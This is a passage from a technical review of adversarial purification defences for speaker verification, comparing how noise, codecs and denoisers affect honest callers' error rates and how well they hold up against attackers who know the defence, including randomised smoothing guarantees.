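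Nor does accuracy on clean speech predict tolerance. The most accurate of the three verifiers without compression was ERes2Net-Large, with an EER of 0.57%. With Encodec at 3 kilobits per second it was the least accurate, at 5.22%. To compare systems that start from different points, *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* expresses the loss as a share of the distance to guessing:

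D = 100 · (EER with distortion − EER without) / (50 − EER without)

By this measure ERes2Net-Large lost 9.4% of the distance and ECAPA-TDNN 6.6%. When both starting values are around 1%, the formula does little more than double the difference in percentage points. It matters more for verifiers or trial lists with high error rates to begin with. (Some entries in Thakur and colleagues' tables look like copying mistakes. At 1.5 kilobits per second, ERes2Net-Large and the third verifier, CAM++, have identical EERs and detection costs on two of the lists. The ECAPA-TDNN figures at that bitrate have no such duplicate.)

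These curves agree reasonably well with the purifier results. In the 2026 comparison, the codecs DAC, SpeechTokenizer and AcademiCodec raised the EER on unattacked speech to 1.70%, 2.50% and 5.35%. At their usual settings they run at roughly 6, 4 and 2 kilobits per second, so EER rose as bitrate fell. The increases are similar to Encodec's or somewhat smaller. DAC added 0.45 percentage points to ECAPA-TDNN's EER in one study and 0.53 in the other.

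It is encouraging that the two experiments agree despite an important difference in method. Thakur and colleagues seem to have compressed both the enrolment and test recordings in each trial, whereas the purifiers processed only the test recording. Compressing both might have hidden some of the damage by making the recordings more alike, but the losses were no smaller. Since nobody attacked these verifiers, the curves show how much verification worsens at each bitrate, but not how much protection that bitrate provides.

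### When the call is already distorted

A caller's speech has usually passed through a microphone, a noisy room and a phone codec before it reaches the purifier. The simplest guess is that the increases in EER add up. If a codec alone raises the EER from 1% to 3%, and a purifier alone raises it from 1% to 2%, the two together would raise it to 4%.

Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, tested this guess on pairs of other conditions. One experiment combined emotional speech with noise at SNRs of 25, 15 and 5 decibels, and two more combined codecs with the speaker's age or with the time between recordings. For verifiers trained to recognise speakers, the combined EER was on average 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points above the predicted sum. Individual combinations in the emotion and noise experiment varied widely, from 5.9 points below the prediction to 13.9 points above it.

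None of those conditions involved a purifier, and Kamel, Dutta and colleagues warn that they could not verify whether the trials matched or whether every condition ran as labelled. Their result is best read as a reason to test purifiers directly on noisy and compressed calls, because adding up separate losses could give a badly wrong estimate for a particular kind of call.

The same study compared EERs for women and men. Averaged over 12 models, the gap was 0.86 points on clean speech and between 1.2 and 4.9 points with various kinds of noise. If the increase is real, a purifier that adds noise could raise error rates more for one group of customers than for the other. But the gap did not grow steadily as the noise got louder, and the noisy tests used only 555 trials per group instead of 5,000, which produces larger gaps by chance alone.

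Each EER in the sweeps uses a threshold chosen for that one level of distortion, but a bank receives calls from many phones and networks at once. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), which describes a new verifier, uses a stricter test. It makes 26 degraded copies of the VoxCeleb1 trials with different codecs and other changes, then pools all the scores to calculate a single EER, so one threshold has to work for every kind of degradation. Pooling the scores of purified recordings from different channels in the same way would reveal a purifier that shifts scores by different amounts for different callers.

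The noise and codec sweeps above are also limited because they all used VoxCeleb1. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, argue that low error rates on this kind of media speech do not fully show how a verifier will perform in use. Their benchmark has 9.15 million trials, divided into 26 sets across 11 groups of scenarios, and would be a much broader test of a purifier.

### Detectors of synthetic speech may object first

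Many verification systems also run a detector that tries to reject computer-generated speech. If the purifier comes before this detector, an honest customer's purified speech has to pass both the detector and the verifier.

Such detectors appear to tolerate distortion badly. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) tested a range of them on degraded Russian speech and reported the EER, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies genuine and synthetic recordings at the same rate. The lowest EER was 29.2% with added noise, and between 13.3% and 23.7% with codecs, depending on the codec. Arena-1B had the lowest EER on speech coded with AMR, a mobile-phone codec, at 13.3%, but its EER on noisy speech was 44.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The recordings differ too much for a direct comparison with the verifier sweeps, and a bank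 cannot use an EER to determine how many genuine callers it would reject at its own threshold. Still, noise that raises the verifier's error rate by two percentage points could raise the detector's by far more.

Purifiers that rebuild speech may cause synthetic-speech detectors to flag genuine speakers. These detectors learn to find the traces that speech generators leave, and many generators produce their final waveform with a vocoder or the decoder of a neural codec. Genuine speech that has passed through the same kind of network may carry the same traces. Flagging it would be correct in the sense that a machine generated the waveform, even though the speaker is genuine. The size of this effect likely depends on which detector and purifier are paired, and it would probably be largest when the detector's training included the purifier's vocoder.

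A detector could easily turn away more honest customers than the verifier's added errors would. If it rejected just 5% of purified honest recordings, a bank with 100,000 calls a day would turn away 5,000 customers, compared with an extra 4,100 a day from AcademiCodec, the most damaging codec in the 2026 comparison.

The obvious remedy is to run the detector on the incoming recording and purify only the verifier's copy. This keeps rebuilt speech away from the detector but also removes the purifier's protection from it. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial perturbations fooled detectors of this kind too.

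### The same noise level is not the same dose

The effect of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 depends mainly on how loud the speech is. With this noise added, a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 would have an SNR of 20 decibels, one at 0.05 would have 14, and one at 0.02 would have 6. In the 2026 sweep, a similar drop in average SNR, from 18 to 6 decibels, doubled the EER. The noise may therefore reduce accuracy much more than the average suggests for a customer who speaks quietly or holds the phone away from her mouth.

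The same problem affects comparisons between collections. With noise of 0.01, Bai, Chen and colleagues' audiobook recordings had an SI-SDR about 2.5 decibels higher than their YouTube recordings did, so the audiobooks would need noise of about 0.013 to be equally distorted. Two papers that report the same noise level on different collections may therefore have tested noticeably different amounts of distortion.

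The length of the recording matters because a verifier combines evidence from all its windows. Three seconds of speech give about 300 windows and thirty seconds about 3,000. If the noise disturbed each window independently, the average disturbance over the longer recording would be about a third as large (1/√10). A longer recording does not help to recover faint high frequencies that disappear under the noise, because they are missing from every window.

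Joshi and colleagues limited their test recordings to five seconds, which may partly explain why noise followed by a vocoder did so much damage. Recording length can also change the scores themselves. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) presents a scoring method that adjusts for duration and recording conditions, so that a bank does not need a new threshold for each. Without such an adjustment, a purifier and a short recording could each push an honest customer closer to rejection.

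A verifier's tolerance for distortion also depends on its training. Developers commonly add noise and reverberation to training speech, as Bai, Zhang and Li did, which teaches the verifier to ignore some kinds of distortion better than others. In Joshi and colleagues' identification tests, a system trained with recorded background noise got 87.3% of speakers right under random noise of 0.2, and 97.0% after they retrained its last layers with random noise. A sweep of distortion levels on one verifier therefore describes that verifier with that training, and a bank would have to repeat the sweep on its own verifier.

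A purifier could scale its noise to the loudness of each recording. This would spare quiet speakers, since the harm to an honest customer depends on the ratio of noise to speech, but it could also weaken their protection. By Joshi and colleagues' rule, the noise needed to stop an attack is roughly ten times the size of the perturbation, and an attacker who sends a digital file need not make his perturbation fainter when the speech is quiet. If he keeps it at 0.0009 and the purifier reduces its noise from 0.01 to 0.004 for a quiet recording, the noise falls from about eleven times the perturbation to about four times. In the 2023 sweep, where the attacker's limit was also 0.0009, the EER under attack was 5.61% at a noise level of 0.005 and 23.19% at 0.002.

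## Does speech that sounds better also verify better?

Better-sounding speech does not reliably verify better. Severe damage tends to ruin both sound and verification, but milder purifiers often rank differently on the two. In the 2026 comparison by Bai, Chen and colleagues, the purifier combination with the highest PESQ score caused more verification errors than it did without its final step, which improves the sound.

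### A denoiser improved the sound but not the verification

Bai, Chen and colleagues trained a denoiser to remove PnP-Diff's noise. It greatly improved the sound but did not lower the verifier's errors. In the table, the attacked speech is VoxCeleb1 after 50 steps of MI-FGSM. For unattacked speech, the quality scores come from LibriSpeech audiobooks and the EERs from VoxCeleb1.

| Measure | Attacked, PnP-Diff alone | Attacked, with denoiser | Unattacked, PnP-Diff alone | Unattacked, with denoiser |
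|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.61 | 3.59 | 1.43 | 3.27 |
| SI-SDR | 13.1 dB | 21.1 dB | 15.2 dB | 23.3 dB |
| STOI | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.971 |
| Predicted listener score | 1.27 | 2.07 | 2.34 | 3.63 |
| Word error rate | 6.15% | 5.80% | 3.14% | 4.83% |
| EER | 4.45% | 5.45% | 1.75% | 2.35% |

The denoiser more than doubled PESQ and cut distortion power to about a sixth, but the EER rose by about a third on unattacked speech and by about a fifth on attacked speech.

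Neither increase is conclusive by itself, but the denoiser made the result worse in all ten tests in which the attacker ignored the purifier. The largest difference was under 200 steps of MI-FGSM, where the EER rose from 3.65% to 5.20%. This added 31 false acceptances and 31 false rejections, and the increase is about 2.4 times its standard error. The ten tests share the same speakers, so their results are not independent, but none suggests that the cleaner sound helped the verifier.

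This is likely because the denoiser was trained only to predict the added noise accurately, not to keep voices distinct. PnP-Diff's own training did use a verifier's embeddings, so it could learn noise that the verifier tolerates, and removing that noise may undo some of the benefit of that training.

The word error rate also suggests that the denoiser altered the speech, not just the noise. On the audiobooks, the rate rose from 3.88% for unprocessed recordings to 4.83%, although every other quality measure in the table improved.

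Bai, Chen and colleagues also tried AudioPure's released denoiser after PnP-Diff, and it changed almost nothing. PESQ on attacked speech went from 1.61 to 1.62, and EER on unattacked speech went from 1.75% to 1.80%. They attribute this to the denoiser being trained on ordinary random noise, which differs from the noise PnP-Diff adds.

### Some bad-sounding speech verifies well

The next table lists all eight purifiers for which Bai, Chen and colleagues published quality scores, from highest to lowest PESQ. The quality scores are for unattacked audiobooks, and the attacked EERs are for 50-step MI-FGSM attacks.

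| Purifier | PESQ | SI-SDR | STOI | Unattacked EER | Attacked EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 3.27 | 23.3 dB | 0.971 | 2.35% | 5.45% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.59 | 1.4 dB | 0.914 | 2.50% | 9.85% |
| PnP-Diff with AudioPure's denoiser | 1.44 | 15.2 dB | 0.944 | 1.80% | 4.35% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.43 | 15.2 dB | 0.943 | 1.75% | 4.45% |
| AudioPure | 1.30 | 14.9 dB | 0.925 | 2.90% | 3.85% |
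| Random noise, s.d. 0.01 | 1.29 | 14.9 dB | 0.925 | 2.95% | 3.80% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 1.10 | 5.1 dB | 0.847 | 2.40% | 4.10% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 1.04 | −10.1 dB | 0.612 | 4.30% | 6.70% |

The SpeechTokenizer codec distorts speech about 20 times as much as random noise does, as measured by SI-SDR, though much of that distortion is probably harmless changes in phase. The verifier made no more errors on unattacked speech after the codec than after the noise (2.50% versus 2.95%, a difference that could be due to chance).

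More surprisingly, the verifier still decided more than 95% of unattacked trials correctly after purification with PnP-Gaussian, whose output contains about ten times as much distortion as speech. PnP-Gaussian adds its learned noise directly, without the diffusion schedule that limits the noise in PnP-Diff. STOI was 0.61 on the audiobooks and only 0.54 on attacked speech, where purification changed nearly a quarter of the words in Whisper's output. The verifier may have stayed this accurate because PnP-Gaussian learned its noise against that same verifier, so another one might do worse.

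Speech can also stay easy to recognise while becoming harder to verify. The random noise did not raise the word error rate on the audiobooks, but it more than doubled the EER on unattacked speech.

### How well does a quality ranking predict an error ranking?

One way to summarise the table is to rank the purifiers by PESQ and again by EER, and compare the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

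ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of purifiers and d is the difference between a purifier's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. With both measures ranked from lowest to highest, the squared differences for PESQ and unattacked EER add up to 134, so

ρ = 1 − 6 · 134 / (8 · 63) = −0.60

Purifiers with higher PESQ tended to cause fewer errors on unattacked speech. The other measures showed the same pattern. Their correlations with unattacked EER were −0.71 for SI-SDR, −0.68 for STOI, −0.55 for the predicted listener score and 0.49 for word error rate, which is positive because a lower word error rate is better. The PESQ result is the same whether the scores come from attacked VoxCeleb1 recordings or unattacked audiobooks, because the eight purifiers rank in the same order on both.

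But with eight purifiers, a correlation stronger than about 0.74 in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty, and none of these correlations is that strong. The PESQ correlation also depends heavily on PnP-Gaussian, which has the worst PESQ and the worst unattacked EER. Without it, the correlation weakens from −0.60 to −0.39.

The eight purifiers are also not fully separate cases. Five of them use PnP noise, AudioPure behaves almost exactly like random noise, and AudioPure's denoiser hardly changes PnP-Diff's output. Counting each of those near-identical pairs once leaves six purifiers. The correlation stays at −0.60, but with only six purifiers its magnitude would have to be near 0.9 to stand out from chance. Some of the ranks are also arbitrary, since unattacked EERs of 2.35%, 2.40% and 2.50% differ by only one to three errors of each kind. The two gentlest purifiers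 in the comparison, DAP and the codec DAC, are missing because Bai, Chen and colleagues did not publish quality scores for them.

For attacked speech, the relationship is reversed, with higher PESQ going with a slightly higher attacked EER (ρ = 0.36). The purifiers' own damage to the speech affects this correlation, and it accounts for most of PnP-Gaussian's attacked EER. Subtracting the unattacked EER leaves roughly the part of the attack's effect that survived purification, which has a correlation of 0.74 with PESQ.

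This correlation is barely statistically significant and comes from the same small set, so it is only weak evidence. It is plausible, though, because a purifier that changes a recording less, or restores it more faithfully, can also preserve more of the perturbation. If it holds, high PESQ after purification might be a reason to check the protection more carefully.

### DAP sounded good, but its listening test was small

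In 2023, Bai, Zhang and Li designed DAP partly to improve on the sound of earlier purifiers. They measured quality on speech attacked with PGD:

| Purifier | SI-SDR | STOI | Wideband PESQ | Narrowband PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 dB | 0.991 | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| Median filter | −16.4 dB | 0.632 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Random noise | 12.6 dB | 0.867 | 1.56 | 2.35 |
| DAP | 11.5 dB | 0.932 | 3.12 | 3.72 |

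The median filter is the clearest example of poor sound quality coinciding with poor verification. It scored worst on every measure and raised the EER on unattacked speech from 0.83% to 27.85%.

The comparison between DAP and random noise is harder to interpret because Bai, Zhang and Li did not specify which of their two DAP models produced the quality scores. The SI-SDR of the noisy recordings suggests a noise level of 0.01. If the scores came from the briefly trained model, whose error rates were close to those with the noise, DAP doubled PESQ with practically no effect on verification. If they came from the longer-trained model, DAP caused fewer errors for honest users than the noise did but let more attacks through. Either way, the large gain in PESQ did not come with a clear improvement in both error rates.

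DAP's listening test had only five listeners and 50 recordings. The listeners heard no difference in 52% of cases and significant noise in 12%.

These percentages are imprecise. If they come from 50 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 24% for significant noise and about 39% to 65% for no audible difference. If each of the five people judged every recording, there would be more judgements, but they would not be independent, because noise in a recording would affect all five judgements of it.

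A larger test of the same kind would still leave important questions open. It could not rank DAP against other purifiers, because listeners heard no recordings from them. Bai, Zhang and Li do not report including pairs of identical recordings, which would have measured how often people imagine a difference. They also asked what differences people heard, not whether the recordings sounded like the same person. That omission matters most for verification, because a recording can be free of noise and still have lost something that identifies the speaker.

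### Listeners and verifiers depend on different detail

Quality measures give most weight to loud or audible parts of the speech. A verifier's features are the logarithm of the energy in each band, so a proportional change in a quiet band affects them as much as the same proportional change in a loud one. Suppose one high band holds 0.01% of a recording's energy, and a denoiser removes 90% of its amplitude in some windows. The SI-SDR is still about 41 decibels or better, and a listener may not hear the loss under louder sounds. But the verifier's feature for that band drops by 20 decibels in every affected window.

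Steady hiss, by contrast, is easy to hear and lowers PESQ sharply, but a verifier trained on noisy recordings can tolerate much of it. This would explain how PnP-Diff combines a PESQ of 1.43 with an EER of only 1.75% on unattacked speech.

Researchers noticed this mismatch well before diffusion purifiers. In *VoiceID Loss*, Shon, Tang and Glass (2019) put a conventional denoiser, trained to make noisy speech match clean speech, in front of a verifier trained on both clean and noisy recordings. The denoiser lowered the EER from 17.45% to 15.96% on speech with very loud music. It raised the EER from 10.52% to 11.52% on speech with small-room echo, adding nearly 200 false acceptances and nearly 200 false rejections. They also measured PESQ and STOI and concluded that better quality did not imply better verification. Their verifier was much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures matter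 less than the fact that the denoiser's effect changed direction between conditions.

Modern generative denoisers can also invent detail. *PASE* (Rong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this an acoustic hallucination when it changes the speaker's characteristics and a linguistic hallucination when it changes the words. According to *AuraSE* (2026), all three main families of generative speech enhancement risk producing fluent speech with altered words or speaker identity.

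Rong and colleagues compared ways of training the part of their system that removes noise from a network's internal description of speech. The best one raised a predicted listener score from 1.44 for the noisy recordings to 3.42, higher than the 3.26 for the original clean speech, but speaker similarity to the clean recordings fell from 0.77 to 0.57. They attribute this to the network's last layer, which describes mainly which sounds a person spoke and leaves out much of how that person's voice sounds. A vocoder working from that description has to fill in some of the voice itself. The full system therefore adds information from the network's first layer, which retains more of the speaker's identity.

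Invented detail may also partly explain why PnP-Diff's denoiser didn't help. In Bai, Chen and colleagues' plot of the verifier's features, PnP-Diff with this denoiser was the only purifier that kept the high-frequency component. A component can be in the right place and still differ in the fine structure that separates two similar voices. The plot covers a single recording, so it can't establish that this happened, but it does show that a more faithful-looking plot doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

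Making speech sound better can also make it less like the original speaker's voice, depending on the system and the recordings. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 21 teams that competed to repair badly damaged speech. Listeners rated every team's output above the unprocessed recordings, which averaged 1.88 out of 5. Eighteen teams also raised speaker similarity, but three lowered it. One of those three had an average listener rating of 3.39, among the better results, but reduced speaker similarity from 0.64 to 0.58. Another had the highest score on DNSMOS, an automatic quality predictor, but the lowest speaker similarity, 0.48.

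For most teams, then, sound quality and speaker identity improved together. But these systems started with noisy, distorted recordings. An honest customer's call is often much cleaner, so removing noise helps less, and the purifier can still remove part of the voice.

Chou, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*, found a similar split with speech mixed with scanner noise. One widely used system, Denoiser, improved STOI and made individual speech sounds easier to recognise, but it reduced the similarity of speaker embeddings. The result shows that the choice of measure matters, but it can't be used to estimate the loss after purification, because MRI noise is far louder and more regular than anything a purifier adds.

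Purification can also move embeddings. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that in the embedding space of voice-cloning models, purified speech drifted from the original and different speakers moved closer together.

People may not notice when processing makes a speaker harder for a verifier to recognise. *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (Joubaud, Hauret and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that restores missing frequencies in speech recorded through the body, for example with a throat microphone. In earlier tests, the system had made speakers harder for a verifier to recognise. In the listening test, 22 volunteers each judged 100 pairs of sentences, deciding whether both sentences in a pair came from the same speaker. The processing made no significant difference to their accuracy, except for women recorded with the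 throat microphone, where accuracy fell by 6 percentage points.

The volunteers made errors in about 10% of cases even with an ordinary headset microphone, so a small loss of speaker identity could easily have gone undetected. Joubaud and colleagues suggest that variation between listeners hid part of the effect.

The same study also gives some evidence that embeddings reflect what people hear. Across the recording conditions, the similarity of speaker embeddings correlated with listeners' judgements at 0.90. However, the calculation included both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, and the large difference between those groups may account for much of the correlation. A verifier could still detect small changes in a voice that listeners miss.

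## How much more distortion is needed when the attacker knows the defence?

Noise that stops almost every attacker who ignores the purifier may do little against one who takes it into account. In Bai and colleagues' 2026 tests, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave an EER of 3.80% when the attacker knew only the verifier and 41.60% when the attacker also knew the purifier. A mathematical guarantee against perturbations of the size they tested would take about ten times as much noise, which would be roughly 8 decibels louder than the speech in their recordings. With codecs rather than noise, more distortion may not help at all.

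### Why a purifier can look both gentle and strong

An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier P searches for a perturbation δ that raises s(x + δ), the similarity score of the recording he sends. But the bank's decision depends on s(P(x + δ)). A slight disturbance from P can break the precise pattern the perturbation relies on while barely affecting honest users, so the purifier seems to give strong protection with little distortion. The purifier and verifier together may still be as vulnerable as the verifier alone, but this attacker doesn't search for perturbations that work against both.

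An informed attacker searches for a perturbation that raises s(P(x + δ)), under the same limit. He can also send anything the unaware attacker sends, so if he searches well enough, he does at least as much damage. To stop him, the purifier has to defeat every perturbation within the limit, including those that would not fool an unprotected verifier.

An attacker who knows the defence may still search badly, so a low error rate can mean either that no harmful perturbation exists or that the attack failed to find one. A better attacker could therefore cause an error rate at least as high as the one measured under an informed attack. If an informed attack does clearly less damage than an unaware one, its search has failed.

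### Every purifier in the 2026 test lost protection

Bai and colleagues gave the informed attacker the design and parameters of the purifier and the verifier, and computed gradients through both. They again attacked ECAPA-TDNN with 50 steps of MI-FGSM. They then removed the purifier and scored the same attacked recordings with the verifier alone.

| Purifier | EER, unaware attacker | EER, informed attacker | EER, informed attacker, purifier removed |
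|---|---|---|---|
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| PnP-Diff | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff with AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35% | 11.95% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 5.45% | 20.60% | 5.10% |
| Random noise, s.d. 0.01 | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |

The informed attacker at least doubled the EER for every purifier. Even with the best purifier, the verifier made 187 errors of each kind in 2,000 trials, compared with 82 against the unaware attacker. The top four are hard to rank because the standard error of the difference between any two of them is about one percentage point.

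The best-sounding variant, PnP-Diff with its own denoiser, lost much of its protection against the informed attacker. Its EER was 20.60%, nearly twice that of PnP-Diff alone, a difference of about eight standard errors. Against the unaware attacker, the two EERs differed by only one point. The denoiser may make the purifier's output vary less between noise draws, which gives an informed attacker a more consistent output to attack.

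The table gives little evidence that more distortion restores the lost protection. PnP-Diff is the only purifier that appears at two strengths. Its second step adds about three and a half times as much noise, but lowered the EER under the informed attack by only 1.8 points, which could just about be chance. PnP-Gaussian distorted speech more than any other purifier in the table and did worst. How well the attacker can predict the distortion seems to matter more than the amount of distortion.

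Bai and colleagues did not test DAP or any codec against an attacker who knows the defence. The omitted purifiers include the two that affected honest users least in their main comparison, DAP and the codec DAC.

### Random purifiers are hard to attack fairly

The gap between random noise (41.60%) and AudioPure (10.40%) is puzzling because AudioPure with one step adds the same amount of noise, and its denoising network made almost no difference against unaware attackers. Perhaps the network helps only against informed attackers. It could also make the gradients less useful, in which case 10.40% partly reflects a poor search.

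The purifiers' randomness also hinders the search, because each new draw of noise gives the attacker a different gradient. The attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Chen and colleagues did so in their 2022 tests of speaker identification, and their white-box attacks then got past both random noise and their randomised feature compression.

Bai and colleagues do not mention any averaging. Their attack would still have averaged a little, because their MI-FGSM setting keeps the directions of earlier steps at full weight. But if they used one random draw per step, the whole attack had only 50 draws, each for a slightly different recording. In that case, the EERs for the random purifiers are lower bounds, and an attacker who averaged over more draws would raise them by an unknown amount.

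The last column of the table suggests a possible error in the other direction. A perturbation that works despite changing noise should usually still work without noise, yet the same recordings gave an EER of 41.60% with noise and only 2.40% without it. The verifier may have different weaknesses on noisy speech, or the test may have used the same noise for the attack and the scoring, perhaps through a fixed random seed. In the second case, the attacker would have fitted the perturbation to one known noise pattern, which he could not do against a bank that draws fresh noise for every call. The paper doesn't say which explanation is correct.

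The figure for random noise may therefore be too high and the one for AudioPure too low. A test with fresh noise and proper averaging could change the ranking of the purifiers, but they would probably still work less well against informed attackers than against unaware ones.

### Approximate gradients hid the weakness of a vocoder

An attacker can compute an exact gradient only if the purifier's output changes smoothly with its input. Many codecs and other transformations round values, so a tiny change in the recording usually has no effect on the output but occasionally makes it jump. Researchers then use an approximate gradient, commonly calculated as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

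A poor approximation can make a purifier look safe. In 2021, Joshi and colleagues tested the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder on speaker identification with both kinds of gradient. The table shows how often the system identified the right speaker under an iterative attack.

| Attacker's limit per sample | No purifier | Vocoder, approximate gradients | Vocoder, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.4% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
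| 0.001 | 2.3% | 99.7% | 36.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.8% |

Both columns use the same vocoder and differ only in what the attacker knows. With a limit of 0.01, accuracy was 99.5% when the attacker used approximate gradients and 0.8% when the attacker used exact ones. Joshi and colleagues also ran approximate-gradient attacks of up to 100 steps, some with ten random starting points, but accuracy stayed above 99% even then.

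Joshi and colleagues then used exact gradients in a verification test, which comes closest to showing how much extra distortion a verifier needs. They tested the vocoder alone and with random noise of 0.1 added before it. Several of their EERs are exactly 50%, probably because their calculation capped them there.

| Attacker's limit per sample | No purifier | Vocoder | Noise of 0.1, then vocoder |
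|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.20% | 3.08% | 21.29% |
| 0.0001 | 48.89% | 23.98% | 22.28% |
| 0.001 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 27.89% |
| 0.01 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 49.48% |

The limit of 0.001 is close to the one in the 2026 tests. The vocoder alone gave no protection against attacks within this limit. Adding noise a hundred times the limit lowered the EER to 27.89%, but the noise and the vocoder themselves caused most of the remaining errors.

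The results also cast doubt on Joshi and colleagues' rule of thumb that noise ten times the attacker's limit is enough. In their identification tests, noise of 0.1 kept accuracy at 90% or higher against an attacker with a limit of 0.01, but in the verification test, the same noise added before the vocoder left the verifier performing close to chance against an attacker with that limit.

### Codecs can resist the test without resisting the attacker

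Chen and colleagues' 2022 study with SpeakerGuard tested a much wider range of transformations and found that most became ineffective against informed attackers. Attacks that treated a codec as if it returned its input unchanged worked well against AAC and MP3 with a variable bitrate, but failed against codecs with a constant bitrate, including AMR and Opus. One such attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, reduced accuracy with variable-bitrate AAC by 70.1%.

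The codecs that changed the recording least were the easiest to get past. Chen and colleagues compared each transformation's output with its input and found that variable-bitrate codecs changed the recording much less than constant-bitrate ones. The approximation was therefore nearly right for variable-bitrate codecs, while for constant-bitrate codecs the attacker's gradients pointed in the wrong direction.

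But the constant-bitrate codecs had not removed every harmful perturbation. Chen and colleagues ran FAKEBOB, an attack that needs no gradient from the codec, against the whole system. It reduced accuracy by 53.3% with constant-bitrate AAC and by 16.9% with constant-bitrate MP3. The codecs still made the attacker's work harder. Against constant-bitrate AAC, the attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation needed one with about a hundred times the power, which lowered the average SNR from 53 to 33 decibels. At 33 decibels, the perturbation would still have only about 1/2,000 of the speech's power.

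Randomised transformations, by contrast, failed against white-box attacks that used averaging but stayed effective against most black-box attacks, because the changing output made the attacker's queries less informative. Random noise may therefore still help a bank that can keep its verifier's parameters secret.

A 2026 follow-up, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan), found the same problem with neural codecs in speech recognition. It placed the codecs Encodec, DAC and Mimi in front of two speech recognisers and tested three attacks: one that ignored the codec, one that treated the codec as returning its input unchanged, and one that used a smooth approximation of how the codec chooses codebook entries.

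The informed attack had clearly failed. With Encodec in front of the recogniser Whisper, the unaware attacker could change each sample by up to 0.001 and caused a word error rate of 10.53%. The informed attacker was allowed five times as much distortion but caused a rate of only 7.10%. DAC and Mimi gave similarly contradictory results. The informed attack used only half as many recordings, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. Prescott and colleagues also tracked how much each attack increased the quantity it was designed to maximise, and the informed attack increased it very little, even with larger limits. Any test of a purifier can include this check with almost no extra work.

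The better-informed attack, which used the smooth approximation, did substantially more damage when the codecs used a small or moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number often gave the lowest error rate against unaware attackers, because using fewer codebooks damaged the speech and using more let the perturbation through. But against the better-informed attack, adding codebooks usually lowered the error rate or made little difference, except for DAC with Whisper.

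Using fewer codebooks distorts speech more. If the result carries over to verification, a bank that responded to informed attackers by compressing calls more heavily would harm its customers without gaining security. Prescott and colleagues do not present their attack as the worst case, so an attack tailored to each codec might do more damage.

### Randomised smoothing turns noise into a guarantee

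Every figure so far depends on how good the attack was. Randomised smoothing instead gives a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the decision. It uses a classifier that assigns each recording to a class, such as one of 40 speakers. It runs the classifier on many copies of the recording, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common answer.

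A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the shifted copies cover nearly the same range of recordings as before, so the votes can't change much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the exact limit, known as the certified radius:

R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

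Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The answer cannot change if the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared samples, is less than R. According to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), a standard procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A and gives no answer if p_A is below 0.5.

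Suppose a defender adds noise of 0.01, and 99% of the copies get the same answer. Then p_A is 0.99, p_B is 0.01, and

R = (0.01 / 2) · (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.023

The per-sample limit in the 2026 tests was 30 units, or 30/32,768 ≈ 0.0009 if the units are those of 16-bit audio. Four seconds of speech contain 64,000 samples. If the attacker uses the full limit on every one, the norm of his perturbation is

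0.0009155 · √64,000 ≈ 0.23

That is ten times the certified radius. At the same probabilities, the defender would need noise of about 0.1 for a guarantee. Bai and colleagues also ran a version of PGD that limited the norm itself to 6,400 units, or about 0.2 on the scale used for the radius. A guarantee against that attack would require noise of about 0.08.

Ten times is an optimistic estimate, because the copies agree less often when the noise is louder. If only 90% of them agreed, the radius would fall to 1.28 · σ, and the defender would need noise of 0.18. A longer recording usually gives the verifier more evidence, but it also needs more noise, because the norm of the attacker's perturbation grows with the square root of the number of samples. At 99% agreement, a 30-second recording would need noise of about 0.27.

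The guarantee is deliberately conservative. It covers every possible perturbation within the radius, including ones that no attacker could find, and assumes nothing about the system except its votes. A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, so noise of 0.01 can stop many attacks beyond those it is guaranteed to stop.

Most purifiers that add noise don't provide even the small guarantee, because they use a single noisy copy and the proof applies to the majority vote. To be 99.9% sure that p_A is at least 0.99, a defender would have to run the verifier on 688 noisy copies and get the same answer every time. Joshi and colleagues called their noise defence randomised smoothing but used only one copy, because using more did not improve the results against their attacks.

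### Verification needs a different formula

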